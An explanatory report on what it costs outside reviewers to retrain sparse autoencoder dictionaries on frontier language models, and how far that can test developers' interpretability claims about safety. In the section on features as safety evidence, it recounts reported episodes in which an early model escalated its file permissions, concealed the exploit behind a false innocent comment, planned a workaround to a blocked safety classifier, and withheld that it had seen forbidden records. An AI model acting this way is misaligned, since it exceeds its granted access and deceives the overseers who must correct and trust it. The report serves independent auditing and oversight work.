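# What it costs outside reviewers to retrain a sparse dictionary on a frontier AI model, and whether they can

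## What a dictionary is and which claims a retrained one would test

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that breaks the internal states of a large language model into parts that people can interpret. Researchers also call a trained autoencoder a dictionary and its entries features. Ideally, each feature represents one concept, such as a famous bridge, a bug in a piece of code, or an act of deception. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, have used features as evidence about safety, for example to argue that a model did or did not represent one of its own actions as deceptive. An outside reviewer, such as a university group or a government's AI safety institute, may not want to rely on the company's dictionary. It could instead train a new dictionary on the same model and compare the two. The cost of doing this depends on how a dictionary works, and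 the comparison is more useful for testing some of the company's claims than others.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and passes every token through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, several thousand of them in a large model. Each layer computes something from this list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds the result back to the list. Engineers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the list at one layer for one token.

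A single number in the list rarely means much. The case for dictionaries rests on two hypotheses. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) adopted both in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, when they trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model stores concepts as directions in the space of possible activations. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model can hold more of these directions than the list has numbers, by keeping them nearly perpendicular so that they interfere little. If both are true, nobody can read the concepts directly from the raw numbers, so some procedure has to recover the directions from many examples.

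*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes the second hypothesis. It argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and that a network's own neurons are legible units. Its main example is InceptionV1, an old image model. The neurons in the model's last layer once seemed hopeless to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 percent of them became easy to interpret. If the same holds for frontier language models, a reviewer could study neurons directly without paying for a dictionary. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis, though, and a reviewer checking a claim that a developer has already stated in terms of features would still have to work with features.

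### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for each of n features, where n is the width of the dictionary. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the features, each multiplied by its strength. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, with the notation slightly simplified:

strength of feature i: fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

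reconstruction: r = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

loss: ‖x − r‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖)

Here eᵢ is a list of encoder weights, bᵢ is a single number called a bias, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and c is a constant list. Training starts from random values, determined by a number called the seed, and adjusts eᵢ, bᵢ, dᵢ and c to reduce the average loss over many activations. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the strength of each feature, so that most features stay at zero on most tokens. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error.

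To illustrate the trade-off, suppose an activation has only two numbers, x = (3, 4), the dictionary has three features, c = 0 and λ = 1.

| Feature | Direction | Encoder weights | Bias | Encoder sum | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 0 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −2 | −3 + 4 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.5 | 1.8 + 3.2 − 0.5 = 4.5 | 4.5 |

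Only C is active. The reconstruction is 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6), which misses the true activation by (0.3, 0.4). The squared error is 0.25, the penalty is 4.5, and the loss is 4.75. Every exact reconstruction has a higher loss. C alone at strength 5 has a loss of 5, A at strength 3 with B at strength 4 has a loss of 7, and mixtures of the two fall in between. The penalty is meant to favour one feature over two, and it does so here, but as a side effect it also understates that feature's strength by a tenth.

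Other sparsity rules avoid the side effect. TopK keeps the k largest encoder sums for each token and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, leaves sums above it unchanged and sets those below it to zero. With C's bias at zero, TopK with k = 1 or JumpReLU with a threshold of 2 would give C a strength of exactly 5. The rule matters to a reviewer because it is one of the settings that can change which features the dictionary learns.

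People label the features after this training, either themselves or using another language model, based on the passages where each feature is most active and on its effect on the model's output. The training itself does not assign meanings to features.

Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens. About 2 percent of features were dead in their dictionary of 1,048,576, 35 percent in the one of 4,194,304 and 65 percent in the one of 33,554,432. The largest dictionary was eight times as wide as the middle one but had only a little over four times as many living features, roughly 12 million. They expected better training procedures to reduce this waste. The definition is awkward for safety work because a feature for some rare kind of sabotage, active once in a hundred million tokens, would usually count as dead.

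The reconstruction is also incomplete. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained.

### Features as safety evidence

When developers release a new model, they publish a system card that reports its safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, describes one of the fullest uses of features so far. Anthropic's researchers listed worrying concepts, such as deception and cheating on tasks, and found the corresponding features. They sampled transcripts from training and flagged those where a feature's peak strength fell in the 99th percentile of a reference set. A pipeline built on Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only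 reading about the concept, and people read the worst of the rest.

One episode in the card makes a good test case for a reviewer. During an internal coding session, an early version of the model needed to edit files for which it lacked permission. It got around this by planting code in a configuration file, where the code would later execute with higher permissions than the model had been given, and designed the exploit to disable itself after running. In a code comment, the model gave an innocent reason for this, that it kept later file comparisons clean. Anthropic reports that features relating to strategic manipulation were active as the model ran the clean-up commands, and that a feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active as it wrote the line that triggered the exploit. The cover-up claim is that the model internally represented what it was doing as concealment, whatever reason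 it gave in the comment.

Two pieces of evidence besides the features support the claim. The word "sneaky" appears in the model's description of its approach, and a second tool, which turns activations into short descriptions, produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". But Anthropic acknowledges that the reason given in the comment was technically plausible, so the claim depends heavily on the evidence from inside the model.

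Anthropic describes the dictionary in a single sentence. Its researchers trained the dictionary at a point about two thirds of the way through the model's layers, using a snapshot (a saved intermediate version) from post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The description omits the dictionary's width, the amount of training text and the sparsity rule.

Since April, other tools have taken over much of this work at Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June, describes automated monitoring that used probes, which are simple detectors each trained for one chosen concept, and then primarily natural language autoencoders. The white-box section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, mentions no sparse dictionary. It relies on a natural language autoencoder, in the same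 kind of pipeline as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), shows that the November card for Fable 5.2 again has a section on the model's internals. Anthropic's researchers also keep adding methods. In July, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, presented a way to find the concepts a model is poised to put into words, and applied it to alignment auditing.

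A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in prose instead of as a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One module turns an activation into a written description, a second turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. Both modules start as copies of the model under study, so a reviewer who wanted to repeat the work would have to train two copies of a frontier model instead of the two-layer network that makes up a dictionary. The descriptions can also be wrong. In the June card, Anthropic warns that these tools can hallucinate and declines to treat their output as a reliable readout of the model's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their own case studies with other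 interpretability techniques. A reviewer could use a dictionary for the same purpose, even though the shift in tools has made dictionaries less central to the developer's argument.

Analyses of the model's internals matter beyond single episodes because they form part of each card's alignment assessment, which evaluates whether the model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that, given the alignment assessment, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

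### Three kinds of check, four kinds of claim

A reviewer who doubts the cover-up claim could rerun the developer's recipe with the same snapshot, layer, text, width and settings, and perhaps a new seed. This would catch mistakes and flukes. The reviewer would need a full account of the recipe, far more than a single sentence in a system card, including details that look trivial. For example, Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5 and point out that the number is meaningful only together with their way of scaling the activations.

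In independent training, the reviewer chooses the text, the width and the sparsity rule, and the developer provides only access to the model. The reviewer then looks for a match, a feature close enough to the developer's by a test fixed in advance. A match is good evidence that the feature belongs to the model and is not a product of one company's settings. Failure to find a match is much harder to interpret, because the new dictionary may be too narrow, the text may contain too few examples of the concept, or the feature may have stopped activating during training.

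The reviewer could also test the developer's existing dictionary without training a new one, by running new text through the model and recording which features become active.

These checks do not bear equally on everything a developer might assert about a feature.

| Developer's claim | Rerun of the recipe | Independent training | Test of the existing dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature exists | Good test of flukes and errors | Best test: other text, other settings | Confirms only that the entry is there |
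| It means what its label says | Weak: same text, same examples | Useful: the reviewer labels the match afresh | Best test: the reviewer chooses new text |
| It was inactive in a test | Weak: likely to share the same gaps | Best test: may reveal a feature the developer lacked | Checks the measurement but not the gaps |
| It causes behaviour | Can repeat the experiment with a rerun direction | Can repeat it with an independent direction | Best first test: uses the developer's own direction |

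Retraining most directly tests the claim that a feature exists, which is also the least informative claim. Templeton and colleagues caution against reading much into the mere existence of a deception feature, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Any model trained on enough novels will have some representation of manipulation. The cover-up claim depends on the feature having been active at particular tokens, so a reviewer with a new dictionary should run the same transcript through the model and check whether a matching feature is active at those tokens.

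The cover-up claim looks most open to challenge on what the "concealment" feature means, since the model may only have been tidying up. A reviewer could test this by collecting sessions in which a programmer removes temporary files for ordinary reasons. If the feature is active there too, the label is too strong. Another episode from the same card shows why such labels need care. After a safety classifier blocked the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script, the model planned a workaround. Features for secrecy and policy violation were active, yet the written descriptions of the model's activations presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the circumvention of a check, not a belief that circumvention was wrong. A reviewer can investigate what a feature means with the developer's existing dictionary, without paying to train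 a new one.

Claims that features were inactive are different because they depend on the dictionary containing the relevant features. In another episode, the model was under instructions not to read certain database records, wrote a search that was too broad, and saw the answer to its task. It submitted that answer without disclosing the leak. Anthropic reports that no concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, and infers that the overreach was an accident. This only follows if the dictionary contained a feature that would have been active had the overreach been deliberate. A concept that has no feature, or that falls in the part of the activation the dictionary doesn't explain, won't show up in any transcript. The developer's dictionary cannot reveal its own gaps, and a rerun of the same training would probably leave similar ones. An independent dictionary, ideally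 a wider one trained on more relevant text, could overturn the claim by revealing a suspicious feature that was active at that point. Finding none would strengthen the claim somewhat but not prove it. This is probably the best reason for a reviewer to pay for independent training, because reassurance about a model so often takes the form "we looked and found nothing".

Showing that a feature causes a behaviour requires an intervention such as steering, in which researchers add the feature's direction to the residual stream while the model runs and observe what changes. Anthropic reports only feature activity for the cover-up episode, but it did run steering experiments on a transcript in which the model hunted for login credentials, using a feature labelled as unsafe and risky code. Contrary to what the label suggests, pushing the feature up strongly made the model stop and refuse. Pushing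 it down also suppressed the hunt, because the model never considered the risky step and carried on by ordinary means. In some other settings, a moderate push upwards made the bad action more common, but higher strengths led to refusals. A reviewer who tried only one strength could therefore conclude either that the feature promotes the bad action or that it suppresses it, so the check requires testing a range of strengths, with permission to alter activations as well as read them.

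All of these checks depend on which version of the model the reviewer gets. Anthropic ran its white-box analyses on several early versions of Mythos Preview, and it had not observed the cover-up behaviour in the final one. It also reports that a given feature's effect on the model's behaviour often changed during post-training. If a reviewer trains a dictionary on the final model and finds no match, the result may only reflect post-training changes and not test the original claim. To test that claim, the reviewer would need the developer to share the snapshot it analysed or run the test on that snapshot for them.

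### Where the costs arise

Testing an existing dictionary takes model time and labour. Retraining one requires more steps, in a fixed order. The reviewer first chooses a size, meaning the width and the number of tokens. Scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate computing to the quality of the result, offer some guidance. A rerun uses the developer's choice of size, if the developer discloses it. The reviewer then decides how many runs to do, because two runs that differ only in their seed do not produce identical features. Next, the reviewer has to harvest activations by running all the text through the frontier model and recording the chosen layer. Money alone is not enough for this step, which needs either the model's weights or the developer's cooperation. The reviewer then trains the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues' basic rule is that computing grows with the product of the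 number of features and the number of training steps, so doubling both quadruples the computing. Finally, the reviewer must pay the people who write the code, label the features and decide what counts as a match.

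## Choosing how many features and how much text to train on

A reviewer who trains an independent dictionary has to choose the number of features and the amount of training text, which largely determine the cost. The best published guidance comes from two studies of commercial models. At Anthropic, Templeton and colleagues (2024) measured how the loss depends on the number of features and training length, and used the result to plan their largest dictionary on Claude 3 Sonnet. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16,777,216 features on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens of text.

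### Two ways to balance width and text

Templeton and colleagues varied the number of features and the number of training steps to find the combination with the lowest loss at each computing budget. A step is one update of the dictionary's weights on a batch of activations. They used each activation only once, so more steps meant more text. As the budget grew, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. A reviewer following this rule with a hundred times the budget would train somewhat more than ten times as many features on somewhat less than ten times as much text. Templeton and colleagues warn that the trend may change at higher budgets.

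The balance between features and training text has little effect on the loss, but it does affect other properties of the dictionary. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, mentions cases in which researchers halved the number of features and trained for twice as long. The reconstruction error and the penalty changed by less than 1 percent, but the number of features active on a typical token fell by 30 percent. Two dictionaries can therefore take the same compute to train and reach nearly the same loss, yet describe the activations quite differently.

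Gao and colleagues doubted that the lowest loss for a given budget was the right target. A wider dictionary can reach a low error more easily, and what researchers want from the training is the features, not the reconstruction. So they also measured how much text a dictionary needs to converge, meaning that further training barely reduces the error. For GPT-4, the number of tokens grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the width. Since computing grows with width times tokens,

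computing to convergence ∝ n × n^0.65 = n^1.65

Ten times the width takes about 4.5 times the text and about 45 times the computing.

The exponent gives only ratios, so a reviewer also needs a starting point. In one experiment by Gao and colleagues, a dictionary of 65,536 features converged after 2.0 to 7.9 billion tokens, depending on the learning rate, which sets how large each update is. Scaling that range by n^0.65 gives roughly 3 to 12 billion tokens for 131,072 features, 12 to 48 billion for 1,048,576, and 74 to 290 billion for 16,777,216. OpenAI's largest run used 40 billion tokens, and Gao and colleagues confirm that it stopped before convergence because they lacked the compute to continue. They suggest training for longer than it takes to reach a given loss with the least compute, but stopping short of full convergence. This is reasonable advice, but it leaves a wide range.

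OpenAI's run also wasted much less of its width. By Anthropic's test, only 7 percent of its features were dead, against 65 percent in Anthropic's widest dictionary. That left about 15.6 million live features, more than Anthropic got from twice the width. Gao and colleagues credit two measures. The first, which Anthropic had also adopted, is to start each feature's encoder weights pointing along the feature's own direction. The second is an extra loss term that uses the dead features to reconstruct the error the active ones leave, so that training can adjust the dead features again. This term adds about 10 percent to the computing, a small increase given that up to 90 percent of features died in tests with neither measure.

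All these figures are probably too low for a current frontier model. Within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error with the same number of active features, and widening the dictionary helped them less.

### How slowly the error falls

Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the lowest error they could reach with a given amount of computing:

L = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

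L is the squared reconstruction error, divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. C is the computing spent on the dictionary, as a fraction of the computing OpenAI spent on pretraining GPT-4, the long first stage in which the model learned to predict text. If the fit holds, no amount of computing removes the first 0.09. To halve the rest, C^(−0.084) has to halve, which takes

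2^(1/0.084) ≈ 3,800

times the computing. Suppose a reviewer spends a millionth of GPT-4's pretraining budget. The formula gives an error of about 0.27, of which 0.18 is reducible. Spending ten times as much brings the total down to about 0.24. Halving the reducible part would take 0.4 percent of GPT-4's pretraining budget, far beyond the range of the measurements.

A second formula covers dictionaries trained to convergence and takes account of k, the number of features active on each token:

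L = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With 50 active features this becomes L ≈ 1.68 × n^(−0.181) + 0.19. The error is about 0.39 for 131,072 features, 0.33 for 1,048,576 and 0.27 for 16,777,216, so making the dictionary 128 times as wide removes less than a third of the error. The last figure is an extrapolation, since OpenAI never trained its widest dictionary to convergence. The two formulas also give different values for the irreducible error, 0.09 and 0.19, so neither reliably estimates how much of an activation no dictionary can reconstruct.

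These results come from a single layer, five sixths of the way through the model. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis at all 68 layers of two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, using 844 published dictionaries. Past the earliest layers, widening the dictionary helped most at around five sixths of the depth and less in the middle and final layers. They link the difference to the shape of the activations, because a sum of a few straight directions fits a strongly curved surface poorly. Anthropic's dictionary for Mythos Preview was about two thirds of the way through that model, so OpenAI's formulas may be optimistic for a reviewer working at that depth.

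A low error is only a proxy for useful features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a feature for every possible activation, and would explain nothing. Anthropic warned in its 2024 notes that the relationship between loss and usefulness might break down at sufficient scale. There is some evidence that widening a dictionary does more than lower its error. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 tests for distinctions that a good dictionary should contain, such as the language of a passage or whether a person is alive, and wider dictionaries generally scored better. But in the 16,777,216-feature run, features that could pass these tests began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens. A reviewer who stopped such a run early to save money could end up with a wide dictionary that lacks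 even familiar concepts.

Even the dictionary from the full run missed a good deal of the information in GPT-4's activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth as much computing.

### Fresh text and repeated text

A reviewer can use less text by training on the same activations several times. Once the activations are stored, reusing them doesn't require running the frontier model again. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, tested the limits of this reuse on Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model. They fixed the total number of activations used in training, counting repeats, and varied how many were distinct.

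Quality rose quickly with the number of distinct activations and then levelled off. When a dictionary of 128k features was trained on 1.28 billion activations, using 160 million distinct ones eight times each brought explained variance within half a percentage point of the best result. The number of distinct activations needed roughly doubled each time the number of features doubled, from 20 million at 16k features to 160 million at 128k.

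This near-linear growth is steeper than the n^0.65 that Gao and colleagues found at OpenAI, though Koriagin and colleagues counted only distinct activations, while the OpenAI team counted the total used in training. Templeton and colleagues suggest why growth might be linear. If a concept must occur a fixed number of times in the text before the dictionary learns it, the text has to grow in proportion to the number of features. Gao and colleagues accept that their rule must fail at some width, because each feature would eventually have almost no examples to learn from. If text has to grow as fast as width, ten times the width takes 100 times the compute instead of 45. A cautious reviewer should plan for a figure between the two.

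The saving from repetition is real for common features but doubtful for rare ones. Koriagin and colleagues point out that a concept with frequency p is missing from U independent activations with probability (1 − p)^U, and repeating those activations cannot supply it. A concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would occur 1.6 times on average in 160 million activations, with about a 20 percent chance of not occurring, and its absence would hardly change the average error. With 500 million activations, that chance falls below 1 percent. The experiments also stopped at 128k features, with one training run per setting, so applying the results to wider dictionaries is a guess.

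### How rare a concept a dictionary can hold

For a safety reviewer, the most useful result in the Claude 3 Sonnet study concerns rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and looked for features dedicated to each. They then compared the outcome with how often the name appeared in text similar to the dictionary's training data. In all three dictionaries, a concept became more likely than not to have its own feature at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. As a rule of thumb,

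width needed ≈ 1 / (frequency of the concept × share of features that stay alive)

A dictionary needs about a million live features to capture a concept that occurs once in a million tokens, and about a billion for one that occurs once in a billion.

A narrow version of the cover-up claim might concern a program that deletes itself to hide what it did. If that concept occurred once in 100 million tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration, the reviewer would need about 100 million live features, or 107 million in total if 7 percent die. That is 6.4 times the width of OpenAI's dictionary. Training it would take about 21 times the compute of OpenAI's run under the n^0.65 rule, or about 41 times if text has to grow in proportion to width. With Anthropic's 65 percent death rate, the dictionary would need about 286 million features.

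The extra loss term that kept OpenAI's features alive may also make rare features harder to learn. Once a feature has been inactive for ten million tokens, the term starts adjusting it to fit the leftover error. Gao and colleagues note that this sets a rough minimum of one activation per ten million tokens for a feature. A reviewer looking for something ten times rarer would have to raise the inactivity threshold.

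A broader concept, such as the one behind the Mythos Preview concealment feature, is much easier to find because text about concealment is common. Templeton and colleagues' narrowest dictionary had a feature for secrecy or discreetness. Their examples of more specific ideas, such as biding one's time while hiding one's strength, come from the widest dictionary. Wider dictionaries often split a broad feature into finer ones. For example, one San Francisco feature in the narrowest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the widest. In other cases, the wider dictionaries added features with no counterpart in the narrowest, such as a group about earthquakes.

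A dictionary that lacks a feature for a concept can still represent it through a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues observe that a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. In the same way, a narrow dictionary might represent the self-deleting program through general features for secrecy and for removing files. The reviewer would then have to recognise the combination, which a monitor that checks only single features would miss.

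A reviewer could also change the text. Suppose 1 percent of it comes from a collection in which self-deleting programs are a thousand times as common. Their overall frequency rises to about once in 9 million tokens, which a dictionary the size of OpenAI's could capture. It is unclear how well this would work, because Templeton and colleagues trained on text very similar to the model's own training data. They could not tell whether learning a feature depends on how often the concept appears in the dictionary's text or in the model's. Both companies' choices of text could also be improved. Anthropic's text contained no conversations in the format that Claude uses with its users. OpenAI fed GPT-4 passages of only 64 tokens, which Gao and colleagues suspect is too short to bring out its most interesting behaviour. The cover-up took place during a coding session, so a reviewer would want long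 transcripts of coding sessions.

The frequency rule is based on single words for concrete things, and nobody knows whether it holds for abstract concepts such as intent to deceive. Even for concrete things, many features were missing. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them in their widest dictionary. They think it quite likely that a complete set would have orders of magnitude more features. They estimated that extracting every feature from every layer with the methods of the time would take much more computing than training the model.

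### When extra features add no new concepts

The frequency rule also assumes that live features mostly stand for different concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) show how this could fail in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. Some concepts seem to occupy a curve or surface in activation space, called a feature manifold, instead of a single direction. The days of the week, for example, can lie around a circle.

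A dictionary can approximate a circle with four features, or more closely with 24, each active on a short arc. Every added feature lowers the loss a little. If the circle comes up often enough in the text, another feature for it can lower the loss more than a feature for a rare concept would, and training will favour the extra circle feature.

Michaud and colleagues turn this into a simple model. The i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), so a larger α means frequencies drop off faster. Covering a manifold with m features leaves a loss proportional to m^−β, so a smaller β means extra features keep helping for longer. The number of concepts in the dictionary grows in proportion to its width n when β is larger than α, but only as n^((1+β)/(1+α)) when β is smaller. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for instance, making the dictionary ten times wider gives about 5.4 times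 as many concepts. In one simulation they made only the most common concept a manifold, and a dictionary with 100 million features still found just 3 million concepts.

Nobody has measured α or β for a language model, so we don't know whether real dictionaries behave like this. Encouragingly, when Michaud and colleagues trained dictionaries on artificial manifolds whose points varied in strength as well as position, extra features soon stopped helping. The Claude 3 Sonnet results are mildly reassuring too. If most of the live features in the widest dictionary had been covering a few manifolds, the rarest concepts it could hold should have been more common than the rule predicts, and they were not. That evidence only covers dictionaries with up to about 12 million live features. A reviewer who trains a wider dictionary can check for the problem by counting features that point in almost the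 same direction, as features crowded onto one manifold should.

### The small, medium and large runs

The published results do not establish one correct size, so it makes sense to price three sizes. The last column of the table applies the frequency rule, assuming that 1, 2 and 7 percent of the features die.

| Run | Features | Tokens | Features × tokens (small = 1) | Tokens per feature | Rarest concept likely to have its own feature |
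|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 131,072 | 0.5 billion | 1 | 3,800 | once in 130,000 tokens |
| Medium | 1,048,576 | 3 billion | 48 | 2,900 | once in 1 million tokens |
| Large | 16,777,216 | 40 billion | 10,240 | 2,400 | once in 16 million tokens |

The small run is about the least that would give a reviewer a decent dictionary. Anthropic used the same width in 2024 for tests on small models, training for 200,000 steps of 4,096 activations, or about 0.8 billion in total. Koriagin and colleagues' dictionaries, at about this width, explained 67.3 percent of the variance with 128 million training activations, 71.1 percent with 640 million and 72.0 percent with 1.28 billion. Half a billion tokens should therefore come within a percentage point or two of the best result, at least on a small model.

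The medium run uses the width of Anthropic's narrowest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which had few dead features and several safety-relevant ones. The token count comes from Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale*, which describes collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. This shows that an organisation other than the developer can gather this much data from a very large model. The amount also looks sufficient, because a dictionary of this width would need 1.3 to 2.6 billion distinct activations if the linear trend in Koriagin and colleagues' data continues.

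The large run copies OpenAI's, because OpenAI has completed a run of this size and published both the number of features and the amount of text. The same linear trend implies 20 to 41 billion distinct activations, which is consistent with OpenAI's 40 billion. To make the run practical, OpenAI needed specialised code and had to split the dictionary across hundreds of processors.

All three runs stop before convergence by OpenAI's measure, and the small and medium ones would need at least four times as much training to reach it. More training would lower the error somewhat, so the prices are for usable dictionaries, not the best possible ones at each width.

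The right size depends on the claim under review. The medium run is a sensible choice for finding a broad concealment feature and checking whether it was active during the cover-up. Reviewers need the large run to check the claim that no concerning features were active, and even that run would probably have no feature for a form of misconduct that appears once in a hundred million tokens.

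## How many separate training runs a result needs

The small, medium and large runs each produce one dictionary. That is rarely enough to settle a dispute about a feature, because training with a new seed can produce a quite different list of features. If a reviewer finds no match for the developer's concealment feature, the developer can fairly reply that another seed might have produced one. The strength of that reply depends on how often features recur from run to run.

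### How often features recur

Comparing two dictionaries means pairing up their features, because each training run produces them in a different order. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched each feature in one dictionary with exactly one in the other to maximize the average similarity. They did this once with the decoder directions and once with the encoder weights, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. On Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, two dictionaries of 131,000 features shared only about 30 percent of them.

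On a smaller model, Pythia-160M, two dictionaries of 32,768 features each shared 42 percent of their features. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more with new seeds. About 35 percent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight, and some of these had clear explanations. Overlap rose with longer training and fell with wider dictionaries or more active features per token.

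In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features each on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75 percent of them, but features varied widely. About 52 percent recurred in at least 95 percent of the runs, and 10 percent recurred in at most 5 percent. The average may be higher here partly because the dictionaries were narrower and the matching rule was looser, since it ignores encoder weights.

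The sparsity rule makes a large difference. These are the results of Gerasimov and colleagues for one layer of GPT-2, with the width held constant:

| Sparsity rule | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features recurring in at least 95% of runs | Features recurring in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
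| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with the L1 penalty than with TopK. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the opposite on artificial data built from 16 known directions in eight dimensions. TopK recovered those directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the L1 penalty. GPT-2's activations are probably a better guide to a frontier model than this artificial data, but the disagreement is a reason for developers to disclose their sparsity rule, which Anthropic did not do for Mythos Preview.

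Published rates of how often features recur across training runs vary widely, even for a single tiny model, Pythia-70M. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64 percent of features had a match in both of two other runs when 64 features were active per token, but only 3 percent did when 256 were active. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) used dictionaries twice as wide and reports that fewer than 10 percent of features had a match with similarity above 0.7, whether 40 or 320 were active. Lim and colleagues suspect that training every run on the text in the same order raised their match rate. Paulo and Belrose also used the same order for every run, as did Gerasimov and colleagues.

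A reviewer who trains a dictionary independently would change its width and training text as well as the seed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) tested how these two changes affect dictionaries trained on two large embedding models, which turn a passage into a single list of numbers. About 70 percent of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in all five wider dictionaries, the widest of which had 131,072 features. When the dictionaries were trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 percent of features matched. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, at most 15 percent matched, so similar text alone probably does not explain the overlap. Common features were more likely to recur, which is more encouraging for a broad concept such as concealment than for a rare one.

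### Which features recur

Gerasimov and colleagues call features stable if they recur in at least 95 percent of runs and unstable if they recur in at most 5 percent. To see which kind affects GPT-2 more, they removed features from the dictionary's reconstructions and put the results back into the model. Unstable features are active less often, so the team removed four times as many of them to compensate. Removing stable features still did much more damage to both the reconstructions and GPT-2's next-token predictions.

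The automatic explanations of the two groups also differ. Explanations of unstable features often described spelling, such as words that start with "Tro", and 39 percent of them contained the word "substring", against 11 percent for stable features. Explanations of stable features more often described phrases or broader meanings. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 could tell the groups apart with 88 percent accuracy. An explanation like "concealed or deceptive actions" therefore sounds more like those of stable features, but this is weak evidence about any particular feature.

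Unstable features could still matter for safety despite these results. A feature for a rare kind of sabotage would be inactive on nearly all ordinary text, so removing it would hardly change the average prediction. The unstable features on GPT-2 were active on about one token in 550, far more often than the rare concepts that would justify a large run.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the space spanned by unstable features in one run closely approximates the space they span in another, even though the individual directions differ, so these features are not simply noise. In an artificial test, the team confined 20 of 100 known features to a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the plane, but the individual features in it recurred only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 recurred almost always.

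A reviewer who finds no match could therefore check whether the developer's direction lies in the space spanned by the new dictionary's unstable features. On GPT-2 this test would be lenient, because that space's effective dimension was around 60 percent of that of the whole activation space, so even a random direction would lie mostly inside it.

### The arithmetic of misses

Let p be the chance that a new run contains a match for a given feature. If runs succeed or fail independently, the chance that k runs all miss it is

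(1 − p)^k

A reviewer who wants this chance to be at most 5 percent needs the following number of runs:

| Chance p that one run contains a match | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.30 | 9 |
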